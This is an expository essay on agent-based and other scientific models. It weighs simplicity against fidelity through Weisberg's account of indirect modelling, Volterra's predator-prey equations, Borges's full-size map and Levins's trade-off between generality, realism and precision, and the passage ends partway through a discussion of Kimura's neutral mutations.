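# Simplicity versus fidelity in agent-based models: studying the world indirectly and the risk of overfitting

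## What an agent-based model is, and why a complete copy would not help

An agent-based model is a computer simulation that represents individuals one by one, gives each of them rules of behaviour, and computes what happens when they all act. The individuals, or agents, may stand for people, institutions, animals or microbes. Researchers use these models when they know, or are willing to guess, how individuals behave and want to find out what many of them would produce together, such as a traffic jam or a consensus among scientists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), the method goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, when social scientists built models of cooperation and of segregation, including Thomas Schelling's famous one. Ecologists developed the same technique under the name individual-based modelling.

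Anyone who builds an agent-based model has to decide how much of the world to put into it. Some modellers give their agents two or three rules and an empty grid. Others add weather records, soil maps and laws. Both approaches have been used to study scientific communities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sociologists tended to tie their simulations to data, while the philosophers who took up the method soon afterwards kept theirs abstract and full of idealizations, meaning deliberate distortions or omissions. The debate over simplicity and fidelity is about when to use each approach.

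### What goes into a model

An invented street of 100 houses runs in a closed loop round a park, and in December some households put up coloured lights. The agents are the 100 households, each either lit or dark. Their rule is to copy the neighbours. Every evening, a dark household counts how many of the four nearest houses (two on either side) were lit the night before, and puts up its own lights if the count is at least *k*. Nobody takes lights down. The number *k* is a parameter, which means the modeller can set it to different values. The environment is the loop, which determines who is whose neighbour. The last ingredient is a starting state, which lists the houses lit on the first evening. Here it is five houses picked at random.

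A run is one execution of the program from one starting state. The computer simulates one evening after another until nothing changes, and the modeller then records some collective quantity, here the number of lit houses. The modeller repeats this for hundreds of runs, each starting with a new random five.

With *k* = 1, every run ends with the whole street lit. With *k* = 3, the lights can close a few short gaps between houses that were already lit, but most of the street stays dark for good. With *k* = 2, a lone lit house has no effect, because each of its neighbours counts only one lit house. But if any two of the first five houses are no more than four doors apart, some dark house near them counts two and lights up, and the lights then spread around the entire loop within fifty evenings. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five houses out of 100, and in 30,050,020 of them no two houses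 are that close. So about six runs in ten end with all 100 houses lit, and four in ten end with only the original five. The average is about 62 lit houses, but no run ends near that number, which is one reason to do many runs and look at all of them.

This street is small enough to work out with pencil and paper, but most agent-based models are not. *An Introduction to Agent Based Modelling and Simulation of Social Processes* (Srbljinović and Škunca, 2003) distinguishes the elementary properties of single agents from the emergent properties that appear only in the collective, and notes that there are usually too many interactions to derive the emergent properties from the elementary ones mathematically. The surprises come less from the rules than from the interactions; the figure of six runs in ten, for example, appears nowhere in the rule about counting neighbours.

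Srbljinović and Škunca also describe a difficulty in turning any verbal theory into a program. "People copy their neighbours" is a good theory, but a program must also specify whether all the households look out of the window at the same moment or one after another. The modeller has to fill such gaps with common sense. On this street the choice affects only how fast the lights spread, not which houses end up lit, but in another model it might determine the result.

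Agent-based models can also include many things that equations handle badly, such as agents who differ from one another, act on incomplete information, or are born and die during a run. A modeller can therefore always add more detail, and could give the households incomes, disputes, children and electricity bills.

### Two senses of "simple", two senses of "faithful"

People who recommend simple models may mean models with few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms, or models that can fit few patterns of data. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues call the first parsimony by components and the second parsimony by constraints in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), a survey by cognitive scientists, statisticians and philosophers. They illustrate the second with an untested drug. A model in which the drug does nothing permits only one outcome, while a model in which it may have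 an effect of any size, good or bad, permits every outcome, so no trial could count against it.

A model can easily be simple in one of these senses and not the other. Suppose that each household on the street gets its own value of *k*, from 0 (it lights up without any prompting) to 5 (it never lights up, as it has only four neighbours to count), and that the street starts out dark. Copying is still the only mechanism, so by components the model is about as simple as before. But it is no longer simple by constraints, because the modeller can now reproduce any photograph of the street by giving 0 to every lit house and 5 to every dark one. If the modeller instead keeps a single *k* and adds the weather, the price of electricity and a residents' association, each fixed in advance at a measured value, the model has more parts but still makes predictions that a photograph could contradict.

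Dubova and colleagues cite quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, as a theory that has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. In their account, the two kinds of parsimony, having few components and making precise predictions, go together when the components can adjust to the data or when scientists are unsure about them. Climate models are an example of the second case. They contain many structural hypotheses that researchers dispute, so any one model is compatible with a wide range of outcomes.

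The number of parameters in a model does not determine how flexible it is. Statisticians measure flexibility with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which is roughly the largest number of data points that a family of models can match however those points turn out. In *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, Shalizi warns that this can be much lower or much higher than the number of parameters, and that it is infinite for some families with a single parameter. The textbook example is a sine wave with an adjustable frequency. If the points are suitably placed, then for any subset of them, some frequency puts the wave above zero at those points and below zero at the rest. Counting components is also hard, because it is often unclear what should count as one. The distinction between constraints and components still matters, because they relate to different reasons for simplicity.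 Dubova and colleagues discuss predictive accuracy mainly in terms of constraints, and ease of interpretation often in terms of components.

"Faithful" is ambiguous too. A model's target is the set of features of a real or imagined system that the modeller has chosen to study. Dynamical fidelity is how closely the model's output matches the target's behaviour, and representational fidelity is how closely the model's inner workings match the causes at work in the target. In *Validating Idealized Models*, the philosopher Weisberg makes the same distinction between a target's attributes and its mechanisms, and he begins with two models that illustrate it.

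Beech forests once covered much of central Europe. They were patchy, with trees of different species and ages in different places. Ecologists wanted to know why, but nobody can run an experiment that lasts for centuries. Wissel's 1992 model is a grid of cells, closely related to an agent-based model but with patches of ground in place of agents. Each cell passes through a fixed cycle of open ground, pioneer trees such as birch, mixed forest and mature beech. With that rule alone, the grid becomes patchy only if it starts out patchy. Wissel then added a rule based on the observation that when an old beech falls, the beech to its north is suddenly exposed to full sun, which it tolerates badly, and may die too. With this rule, a random starting state had turned into patches after 170 time steps.

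The second model, BEFORE, published by Rademacher and colleagues in 2004, adds height. It has four layers from seedlings to upper canopy, tree crowns that take up light and space, and storms that knock down the tallest trees. It also produces patches, along with two results that Wissel's model could not produce because it has no storms. Neighbouring cells develop in step with each other while the forest as a whole does not, and the traces of an extreme storm take about a century to disappear.

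If we check only for patchiness, both models have dynamical fidelity even though the causes inside them differ, so a match in output is weak evidence about causes. If every house in a real street lights up, the copying model fits, but so does a model in which a shop sells lights at half price and nobody pays attention to the neighbours. Conversely, the copying rule might be exactly right, and a single run that starts with the wrong five houses could still end with the street dark when the real one lit up. Weisberg cautions that when ranking the forest models by accuracy, it would be wrong to say that Wissel's model misrepresents the height of the trees, because Wissel never tried to represent it.

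### The full-size map

The best-known depiction of a representation that leaves nothing out is *On Exactitude in Science*, a one-paragraph story by the Argentine writer Borges, who passed it off as an extract from a travel book of 1658. The mapmakers of an empire produce a map of one province that is as large as a city, and a map of the empire that is as large as a province. When these no longer satisfy them, they make a map the size of the empire that matches it at every point. Later generations, who care less for cartography, find the map "Useless" and abandon it to the weather.

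Lewis Carroll had told much the same joke half a century earlier, in his novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893). A foreigner called Mein Herr asks the narrator how large a map can usefully be. The narrator suggests about six inches to the mile. Mein Herr's countrymen went on to make maps at six yards to the mile, then a hundred yards, and finally a mile to the mile. They have never unfolded that last map because farmers objected that it would block the sunlight. "So we now use the country itself, as its own map," he explains, and he says that it does "nearly as well".

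Nobody in either story finds a mistake in the map. Borges's map is perfect, but nobody wants it. The Spanish text, which the blogger Natera Orozco reprints, describes it as *Inútil* (useless), so the point does not depend on the translation. Carroll's map would ruin the harvest, and it is unnecessary because the country is already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) cites both satires to support the modest claim that a representation need not be a copy of what it represents. *Verisimilitude in models and simulations*, a blog post on social simulation, uses the term "Borges-class model" for an imaginary model that includes every feature of the terrain, and denies that any such model exists.

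People build a model of something because the thing itself is too large, slow, costly or complicated to study directly. A copy that shared every one of its features would be just as hard to study, so completeness cannot be what makes a model good.

This seems right for paper maps, since about all one can do with a map is look at it. But the owner of a simulation can stop it, restart it from another state, change one thing, and read the value of any variable at any moment. With a simulation of a city that is complete down to the last commuter, a planner could close a bridge, record the delays, reopen it and close another, a thousand times over, without disrupting any real traffic. Nobody can do that with the city itself, so the owner of the copy is better off, and the argument fails at that step.

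Borges is right that a useful model has to differ from its target somewhere. A copy of a city that was complete in every respect would take a day to simulate a day, cost as much as the city, and contain commuters who were bothered by its delays. A simulation that a planner can rerun a thousand times differs from the city in speed, cost and consequences, and those differences make it useful. But it doesn't have to leave out any of the causes at work in the city. It could in principle include all of them and be just as useful.

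In practice, nobody can build a complete copy. Srbljinović and Škunca think social processes are so complex that a maximally faithful replica would hardly ever be possible. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania publication, reports Weisberg's view that models often have to be distorted or incomplete by design, and that size and cost limit them even on supercomputers. A complete copy would also still need explaining. If closing the bridge causes a traffic jam in the simulated city, the planner knows that it happens but not yet why, although the simulated jam is much easier to experiment on than the real one.

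The fable is also limited because both stories are about an extreme case, a map with a scale of a mile to the mile. Borges and Carroll give a reason to stop adding detail at some point before that, but they don't help us find the point, and they give no reason to think that a model with less detail is always better. A walker looking for a footpath would probably prefer a map at six inches to the mile to one at one inch, and the question put to Carroll's narrator is how large a map can be and still be useful.

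Sometimes a sparse model leaves out too much. *Verisimilitude in models and simulations* describes an agent-based model by Sylvester and colleagues of farming in several Kansas counties between 1870 and 1940. Their basic version used real weather data and assumed that farmers maximized profit, and it reproduced historical land use and farm sizes poorly. The researchers blamed the profit assumption, and the post concludes that the model needs farmers with more complicated motives. That may well be right, but Sylvester and colleagues also found that minor adjustments to the farmers' rules dramatically changed the course of land use. When a model is that sensitive, a modeller who keeps adjusting it may match the historical record without having found out what the farmers were thinking.

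## Weisberg's account: studying the world by way of a model

In *Who is a Modeler?*, Weisberg (2004) describes modelling as an indirect way to study the world, because the theorist analyses a model rather than the phenomenon itself. She builds a model that is simpler than the phenomenon and works out how the model behaves. If the model is similar enough to the phenomenon in the relevant respects, she then applies what she has learned to the phenomenon. For example, a simulation of farmers can teach us about real farms in Kansas only if it is similar enough to them in those respects.

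Weisberg published a revised version of the paper in 2007 and a book, *Simulation and Similarity*, in 2013, and his list of steps has changed slightly. The 2007 version has three steps: building the model, analysing and refining it, and assessing how it relates to the world, "if such an assessment is necessary", as Knuuttila and Loettgers quote him in *Modelling as Indirect Representation?* (2017). His handbook chapter *Modeling* (2016) has only two, representation and analysis, and the modeller names an intended target at the start.

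Someone who wanted to study Christmas lights directly would walk down a real street every evening in December, write down which houses were lit, and look for patterns. The modeller instead made up the households and the rule they follow, so whatever she learns from the runs is at first true only of her invented street.

### Volterra's fish

Weisberg's main example is a puzzle from the Adriatic. Fishing fell sharply there during the First World War, so most Italians expected fish to be plentiful afterwards, but some kinds were scarce. The biologist Umberto D'Ancona studied fish market statistics and found that sharks, rays and other predators had increased during the war, while squid, Norwegian lobster and several types of cod had decreased. He took the puzzle to his father-in-law, Vito Volterra, a professor of mathematical physics in Rome.

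Volterra imagined a sea that contained only two populations, one of prey and one of predators. In Weisberg's notation, *V* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. Without predators, the prey multiply at a rate *r* per head. Without prey, the predators die off at a rate *m* per head. The number of catches is proportional to both populations, with *a* as the capture rate, and *b* is the rate at which captured prey turn into new predators. That gives two equations:

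d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − (*aV*)*P*

d*P*/d*t* = *b*(*aV*)*P* − *mP*

In each line, the first term is the gain and the second is the loss. The two populations rise and fall forever. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply and eat down the prey. Many predators then starve, and the prey recover.

D'Ancona had asked about proportions over several years, so Volterra needed averages. The way to find them is to look for the state in which neither population changes. If we set each equation to zero and cancel the common factor, we get

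*P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/(*ab*).

These two values are also the averages over a full cycle, however wide the swings are. Prey numbers grow at a rate of *r* − *aP* per head. Since the prey end each cycle at the number they started from, that rate has to average zero, and it does so only if *P* averages *r*/*a*. The same argument for the predators gives the average of *V*. (Weisberg's draft calls the equilibrium unstable, but strictly it is neutral, as a small push starts a small cycle that neither grows nor dies away.)

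Dividing the average number of predators by the average number of prey cancels the capture rate *a* and gives a ratio of *rb*/*m*. Fishing kills both kinds of fish, so it lowers *r* and raises *m*, and both changes make the ratio smaller. Heavy fishing therefore favours the prey, while a war that stops fishing favours predators such as sharks. Ecologists call the general result the Volterra principle.

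Some invented numbers show how odd this is. Let *r* be 0.6, *m* 0.3, *a* 0.01 and *b* 0.2. Without fishing, the sea holds on average 60 predators and 150 prey, a ratio of 0.4. Now let boats remove both kinds at a rate of 0.1 per head, so that *r* falls to 0.5 and *m* rises to 0.4. The averages become 50 predators and 200 prey, and the ratio falls to 0.25. So there are more prey on average once people start catching them. The reason is that the prey's average, *m*/(*ab*), does not depend on how fast the prey breed. It is the number of prey that the predators need in order to hold their own, and when the nets kill predators too, that number goes up. (This holds only while the boats take prey more slowly than they breed. Beyond that point, both populations die out.)

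Knuuttila and Loettgers think Weisberg overstates when he writes that nobody would have expected this result in advance. D'Ancona already believed that the pause in fishing had helped the predators and wanted mathematical support for the idea. The zoologist Ray Lankester had come close to it in 1884, and Volterra found it in Darwin. They think the new contribution was the proof that predation alone could cause fluctuations in fish populations, at a time when ecologists tended to look for an outside cause.

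The statistician Egon Pearson argued in 1927 that D'Ancona had analysed the fishery data incorrectly, because he had not allowed for changes in fishing techniques. If crews switch to a different kind of net, the share of sharks in the market can change while the share in the sea stays the same. Volterra and D'Ancona continued to defend the model, and maintained that it captured the core factors behind the fluctuations. Even if Pearson was right about the data, fishing still lowers the ratio of predators to prey in Volterra's two-species model. But the change in the Adriatic that Volterra used the model to explain may not have occurred.

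### Mendeleev's cards

Weisberg contrasts Volterra with the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev. When Mendeleev had to teach inorganic chemistry in St Petersburg, he could not find a good textbook, and he looked for a way to order the elements himself. He chose to sort them by atomic weight, valency (the ratio in which an element combines with others) and whether the salts of different metals form similar crystals, rather than by colour, density or melting point. He wrote the elements and their properties on cards and played a sort of patience with them on long train journeys.

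The arrangement of the elements that Mendeleev announced in February 1869 had gaps, and he predicted which elements would fill them. He predicted that one would have an atomic weight of 68 and a specific gravity of 6.0. Gallium, discovered in 1875, had values of 69.9 and 5.96. His predicted atomic weights for scandium (44, measured as 43.79) and germanium (72, measured as 72.3) were about as close.

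Mendeleev ignored almost everything about the elements, but Weisberg does not count him as a modeller, so leaving things out cannot be what defines modelling. Weisberg calls Mendeleev's method abstract direct representation. It is abstract because his cards recorded only a few properties, and direct because those properties belonged to actual elements. Volterra, by contrast, stipulated what his two populations were like rather than starting with real fish and removing one property after another. Weisberg adds that attitudes to omission also differ. People who represent directly usually want to reduce their omissions over time, while modellers choose theirs on purpose.

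Mendeleev is a contentious example. In *Who is a theorist?*, Scerri (2011) agrees with Weisberg that Mendeleev was not a modeller, but denies that he was a theorist either and regards the periodic table as a classification. Weisberg states in the 2007 version of his paper that Mendeleev had no empirical knowledge of any empty slots. Scerri replies that the gaps were plain from the data. No known element lay between zinc, with an atomic weight of 65, and arsenic, at 75, and Mendeleev could not move arsenic to close the gap because its chemistry placed it under phosphorus. If Scerri is right, the table is even more direct than Weisberg thought, since less theory separates it from the measurements. The contrast with Volterra still holds, although Knuuttila and Loettgers note that Weisberg dropped it from the 2013 book.

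Podnieks (2009), in *Is Scientific Modeling an Indirect Methodology?*, attacks the distinction itself. He argues that Mendeleev's method was not very direct, because the atomic weights he used came from a long history of theory and experiment. Knuuttila and Loettgers do not find this very damaging, because Weisberg always counted direct representation as a kind of theorizing. Weisberg's distinction depends on whether the theorist studies the phenomenon by way of a made-up system, and Mendeleev did not.

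### Description, model and target

Weisberg calls Volterra's equations a model description, though scientists often call them a model. For him, the model is what the equations specify. A model can have several descriptions, such as a graph, a paragraph of English and a pair of equations, and one description can fit many models. Volterra's two equations, for example, specify a family of models until someone gives *r*, *m*, *a* and *b* definite values. In an agent-based model, the program is the description, so a programmer who makes a mistake in it has specified a different model from the one she meant to study.

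Descriptions matter less when the model is a physical object. The United States Army Corps of Engineers built a working tidal model of San Francisco Bay to find out what would happen if the bay were dammed, and the engineers could measure the water in the model directly. The fish in Volterra's model, however, can be measured only through the mathematics.

Since a target is only a selection of a phenomenon's features, one phenomenon can supply many targets. Weisberg's example is people speaking English to each other. A philosopher of language might pick out a set of symbols, some states of the world and a channel for transmitting messages. A linguist would include far more about the language, and a communications engineer more about the channel. Weisberg reports a proposal by the philosopher Alkistis Elliott-Graves that modellers may divide up a phenomenon in whatever way is useful, but may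 leave out only what they can omit without distorting the rest.

Some models have no real-world target. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch between "alive" and "dead" depending on their neighbours' states, and people study it for its own sake. The biologist R. A. Fisher thought that the only way to understand why sexual reproduction always involves two sexes is to model an imaginary species with three.

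### The construal

A loop of a hundred units that switch on when enough of their neighbours are on could represent houses with Christmas lights, or equally guests at a round table who start to yawn when enough of the people next to them are yawning. The program doesn't specify which, so the modeller has to decide. Weisberg calls her interpretation the construal, a term he took from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and divides it into four parts.

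The assignment is the specification of which part of the model stands for which part of the target. Sometimes it seems obvious, as when the wing of a model aeroplane stands for the wing of a real one. But an exponential curve can stand for a growing population or a nuclear chain reaction, and chemists use a spring to represent the bond between two atoms, which looks nothing like one. Weisberg observes that modellers often leave the assignment unstated because everyone in their field reads the symbols the same way.

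The intended scope specifies which features the modeller means to represent. Volterra's equations leave out the location of the fish, the climate, and crowding among the prey. Read as a complete account of the Adriatic, they falsely imply that crowding makes no difference, but with a narrow scope they imply nothing about it. Weisberg used the same idea to defend the beech forest model without tree heights. The scope can also exclude features that the model has and the target lacks. The invented street runs in a closed loop, so it has no end houses, but a modeller can use it to study an ordinary street without claiming that the ordinary street is round.

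A modeller can abuse scope by putting anything the model gets wrong outside it, so that nothing counts as a mistake. But scope only determines what she is claiming. If crowding strongly affects real sardines, a prediction about them from equations without crowding may well fail, even if she excluded crowding from the model's scope.

The last two parts state how much dynamical and how much representational fidelity the modeller requires. The dynamical criterion is often a tolerance. A modeller might accept a predator-prey model only if its predictions come within ten animals of the actual numbers. The representational criterion is about whether the model gives the right predictions for the right reasons. For the street, one modeller might require the number of lit houses to be correct to within five on every evening. Another might require only that the model correctly predict whether the lights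 spread everywhere or die out, and a third might insist that real households do count their neighbours' lights.

So there is no single answer to whether a program is faithful to the world. All three of those modellers could run the same code and compare it with the same street, and the model might satisfy only one of them. Weisberg analyses the match between model and target in terms of the features they share and those they don't, and the modeller's standards determine how much each feature counts.

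### Whether the model is dispensable

If the two populations in Volterra's model are much like the fish of the Adriatic, then his equations are roughly true of those fish. It then seems simpler to say that he described real fish approximately than that he studied them indirectly through a model. Weisberg considers this a serious challenge and gives three replies.

He first argues that the objection confuses the finished theory with the work of producing it. While a theorist is analysing a model, she doesn't yet know how similar it is to anything, so she is studying the model itself. A philosopher can redescribe her equations as an approximate account of the world only after she has established the similarity.

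Weisberg also points out that many models are not about any particular thing. Population biologists study models of sexual and asexual reproduction to understand how sex could have evolved, but these models are far too simple to describe any real organism. Some models concern things that are known not to exist, such as Fisher's species with three sexes or a perpetual motion machine, so their equations cannot be approximate descriptions of anything in the world. He concludes that the attempt to describe modelling without models is "hopeless".

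The appeal to practice seems the weakest of these. A witness who describes a burglar to the police doesn't know how accurate the description is, but it is still a description of the burglar. Likewise, the fact that Volterra didn't know how well his equations fitted does not show that they were about something other than fish. The replies about general and impossible cases are harder to answer, but they apply only to modelling without a particular real target, and Volterra had one.

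By 2016, Weisberg was stating the difference between modeling and direct study modestly, as "one of practice and procedure, not necessarily the end product". He writes that a direct study of segregation would begin with a series of census data and might conceivably end with something like Schelling's model. This makes his thesis a claim about how researchers work, which historians can check.

### How Volterra and Lotka worked

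Knuuttila and Loettgers checked Weisberg's account against Volterra's own writings and found that it fits him only in part. Volterra first meant to do something close to direct representation, by isolating the factors that mattered in the fishery and neglecting the others. But the sea was too complicated for him to tell in advance which components could be separated, and the mathematics available to him could handle only certain kinds of process. So he fell back on what Knuuttila and Loettgers call his method of hypothesis, starting from rough, simple assumptions and seeing what followed. Up to this point he resembles Weisberg's modeller.

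But Volterra compared his model with the world from the start, rather than in a third stage. He set out to explain D'Ancona's figures for 1905 to 1923, and he wanted equations that would oscillate because the catches did. He insisted that every basic quantity be measurable, and he wrote to biologists in several countries to ask whether his results agreed with theirs. D'Ancona, by contrast, was content to treat the models as interesting working hypotheses. Weisberg's later wording, in which the modeller names a target at the outset, answers some of this criticism.

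Knuuttila and Loettgers also think that Volterra began with the mathematics, and that it shaped the simple sea he imagined. His term for predation comes from the theory of gases, in which the number of collisions between two kinds of particle is proportional to the product of their densities. He let populations take fractional values because differential equations need quantities that change smoothly. He thought that associations in which the population swings gradually die down, as they do in a mechanical system with friction, were closer to nature than this model, and he spent more than a decade on more elaborate ones.

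Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and physical chemist, arrived at the same pair of equations independently, by a nearly opposite route. He began with a mixture of hydrogen, oxygen and steam, where steam forms at a rate that depends on how much of each substance is present. He generalized this to any system whose components affect one another's growth, and only then looked for special cases to apply it to, rather than starting from a puzzle about fish. In 1920 he published two papers containing equations of this form, one about a biological system and one about a chemical one.

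For Knuuttila and Loettgers, this largely explains why modelling looks indirect. Modellers adapt equations and methods that have worked in another field because they know how these behave and what results to expect. Knuuttila and Loettgers take the idea of a template from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose examples include some agent-based models. If Knuuttila and Loettgers are right, a simplification in a model may not reflect any judgement about which causes are important. An agent-based modeller no longer has to allow fractions of a shark, but may well place the sharks on a square grid and move them in turns because the software makes that easy. It helps to know which features of a model came in that way before defending them as deliberate idealizations.

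Other critics have used historical cases to argue against the distinction altogether. The 2007 paper gives Darwin's account of how coral reefs form as another example of direct representation. Knuuttila and Loettgers report that the philosophers Raphael Scholl and Tim Räz disagree, arguing that Darwin and Volterra were both modelling because neither had good enough access to the system he was studying. In their view, Darwin showed how reefs actually form, while Volterra showed only how the fluctuations in fish populations might have come about.

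### Imagined fish, real fish and tools

Philosophers who agree that modellers study the world indirectly still disagree about what a model is. Godfrey-Smith, who developed the indirect view at about the same time as Weisberg, thinks of a model as an imagined system. On this view, Volterra's predators are imaginary animals that would be made of flesh if they existed, rather than mathematical objects. This fits the way scientists talk when they tell each other to imagine a certain kind of population. In *Simulation and Similarity*, Weisberg objects that two people who read the same equations may imagine different things, and it is unclear whose imagined system is the model. He instead treats a model as a mathematical, computational or physical structure together with the modeller's construal of it.

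Both positions have trouble explaining how a model can be similar to the thing it represents. An imaginary shark has no weight or appetite, so it is hard to see how it can resemble a real one, and a mathematical structure has even less in common with a fish. Adam Toon and Arnon Levy, two philosophers who reject the idea that modelers study the world indirectly, avoid the problem by doing without the model as a separate object. In their view, Volterra's equations are a prompt to imagine the real fish of the Adriatic as simpler than they are, much as children in a game imagine that a tree stump is a bear. Levy adds that such a description can be partly true. Volterra's is right that sharks eat smaller fish and decline without them, if D'Ancona's picture of the fishery is correct, but wrong that nothing else affects their numbers.

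This is an attractive account of models with a definite target, and it may be the best one for Volterra's model. It works less well for models of a three-sexed species or the Game of Life, which have no real target to imagine differently. For someone deciding how much detail to include, the choice between these views probably matters less than philosophers suggest, because both require the modeller to state what she is claiming. On Levy's view, she has to say which part of a simplified description is true. On Weisberg's, she has to say which features are in scope and how closely they must match.

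The philosopher Tarja Knuuttila, who co-wrote the study of Volterra and Lotka, thinks this discussion starts in the wrong place. Knuuttila (2011), in *Modelling and representing*, complains that philosophers keep examining the relation between a single model and a single target, whereas scientists usually work with many related models and learn a great deal from building and manipulating them. She treats models as epistemic tools, artefacts that people make to investigate particular questions. A tool is useful partly because of its restrictions. On this view, omitting the weather allowed Volterra to find out whether predation could produce fluctuations on its own, so the omission was not a flaw he had to excuse or correct later.

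Sartori (2026), in *Representation and Artefactualism*, tries to reconcile this position with the older one. He grants Knuuttila that a model need not represent any target. Somebody only has to interpret an object so that it displays certain properties, as a swatch in a curtain shop displays a colour and a fabric but not the country it came from. When a model does have a target, he argues, the model needs a key, a rule that translates its properties into those the modeller attributes to the target, but it need not be similar to the target. The scale of a map is a key, and so is the factor that converts the dimensions of a model bridge into those of a real one. The representation is accurate if the target has the translated properties. An inaccurate model still represents its target, as a treasure map with the cross in the wrong place still represents the island.

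Sartori's proposal accounts better than plain similarity does for models that distort their targets systematically. In the street model, for example, one step might stand for three real evenings, and a critic who objected that real households take longer to make up their minds would have overlooked the key. But a modeller can also choose the key after seeing the result it is meant to match. An engineer knows the scale of a model bridge before she puts any weight on it, whereas the street's modeller could wait to see how fast the lights spread in reality before deciding how many evenings a step stands for. The speed would then match even if the copying rule were wrong. Sartori accepts that support for a claim about the target has to come at least partly from outside the model, such as from a well-confirmed theory or other evidence about the target.

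## Judging a model by the purpose it serves

A modeller's construal includes a standard for how closely the model must match its target. She could set that standard almost anywhere, but a sensible choice depends on what she wants to do with the model. Weisberg uses the term "representational ideals" for the goals that guide how someone builds and judges a representation. He thinks modellers can choose these ideals for good reasons rather than simply inherit them from their field.

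### Completeness and its alternatives

The most demanding ideal is Completeness, which requires a representation to include every aspect of the phenomenon, and all the external causes of its properties, with unlimited precision. Nobody expects to achieve this, but it can still serve as a goal, because the more complete of any two attempts is better and the way to improve is always to add detail. Weisberg thinks that people who represent the world directly may hold this ideal, but that modellers never do.

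Modellers may have several other ideals. They may want the simplest model that still reproduces the qualitative behaviour of interest, or a model that covers as many phenomena as possible, including ones that don't exist, which Weisberg calls p-generality. They may also include only the most important causes, or aim for the most accurate and precise output. These ideals often conflict. For instance, a modeller who wants the most accurate output may have to include minor causes that someone interested only in the main ones would drop.

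Weisberg illustrates the choice with two cases about killing pests. In the first, we spray aphids with an insecticide and end up with more of them. The insecticide also kills the wasps that eat aphids, so the Volterra principle may explain what happened. A theorist who wants to know how such poisons affect predators and prey in general should aim for p-generality. The ecologist Joan Roughgarden did this by examining Volterra's equations along with versions in which the prey suffer from crowding or the predators can eat their fill. In all of them, the poison increased the number of prey relative to predators. She answered her question without describing any particular field of aphids in detail.

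In the second case, a biologist advises a health department during an epidemic that rats are spreading. She has to predict how particular poisons will affect the number of rats. Her model doesn't need to apply to aphids too, so she should aim for the most accurate output. Weisberg adds that correctly representing how the rats and cats affect each other is secondary.

That last point is doubtful, as an invented harbour with 150 rats and 45 cats shows. The rats' growth rate per head would be 0.6 if they had plenty of room and no predators. Crowding lowers it steadily, to zero at 600 rats, and each cat lowers it by another 0.01. At 150 rats, crowding brings the rate down to 0.45, which the 45 cats exactly cancel. Suppose the department then puts down a poison that kills rats at a rate of 0.1 per head and doesn't harm the cats.

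If the cats live on rats and need 150 of them to maintain their own numbers, the rats eventually return to 150 and the number of cats falls to 35. But if households feed the cats and so keep their number at 45, the number of rats falls to 50. The two models give the same numbers for the harbour before the poisoning, but their predictions for the rats afterwards differ by a factor of three. An adviser who judged the models only by how well their output matched past counts could not choose between them. She would also need to find out whether the cats live on rats or are fed by households.

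### Levins's three-way trade-off

Weisberg's approach to choosing an ideal comes from the ecologist Richard Levins, who asked what a modeller must give up to get something else. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, begins by rejecting a one-to-one mathematical copy of nature. He estimated that such a copy would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the time could not have solved the equations, and he thought the solution would have had no meaning for us anyway. Computers are now far faster, but speed alone doesn't give us the parameter values or make the solution understandable.

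Levins claimed that a manageable model cannot maximize generality, realism and precision at once, so biologists sacrifice one of them. Many fishery biologists give up generality. They measure the few quantities that matter to one species in the short term and make numerical predictions they can test. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism by using equations like Volterra's, hoping that the errors are small or cancel out. Levins preferred to give up precision. For example, he would assume that one quantity rises with another without specifying by how much. He could then predict that species in an uncertain environment will use a wider range of conditions, but not how wide.

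What counts as realistic also depends on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew that environments vary. They wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could produce evolutionary change, and letting the strength of selection vary between 0.001 and 0.01 would only have complicated the model. As Levins describes in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), biologists later asked whether a varying environment could reduce genetic diversity, so they let the strength of selection fluctuate at random. But that model was useless for studying whether populations can keep up with changes in their environment, because it made each year's conditions independent of the last year's.

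Levins describes a case in which added detail makes a model less realistic. Plants need nutrients, so a model may reasonably contain a single variable called "nutrients". A modeller who replaces it with zinc and magnesium adds correct information but implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium matter less. Anyone who tries to improve a simulation by adding whichever details are available risks the same mistake.

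The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober attacked the trade-off in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). They defined the three terms more strictly than Levins had. On their definitions, one model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it gives point predictions. They then compared two equations for the growth of a population of size *N*:

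d*N*/d*t* = *rN*

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* + *αN*²

The extra term represents crowding. Setting *α* to zero turns the longer equation into the shorter one, so the longer equation applies wherever the shorter one does. A modeller can therefore gain realism without losing generality.

Levins replied that he had never denied this. He had said only that modellers cannot maximize all three qualities at once. A bad model can be improved in every respect, but eventually the modeller can improve one quality only by making another worse. He asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms if extra terms always improved all three.

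He also objected that, to a biologist, zero is a special value of *α*. If *r* is 0.1 and *α* is −0.0001, the population levels off at 1,000, but if *α* is zero, it grows forever. Anyone who includes the *α* term has to look for crowding and measure it. The longer equation is also less parsimonious by constraints, because it allows both kinds of growth until someone gives *α* a value. After that, it makes sharper predictions about fewer populations.

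Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, defends a middle position. She reads Levins's claim as a practical point about scientists with limited means, not a logical one, and argues that different questions call for different strategies. One of her examples is the geneticist Motoo Kimura's calculation for neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm the organism. In a population of *N* organisms with two copies of each gene, 2*Nu* such mutations appear in each generation, where *u* is the mutation rate. Each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. Multiplying the two gives *u*, so the rate at which neutral mutations take over does not depend on population size.

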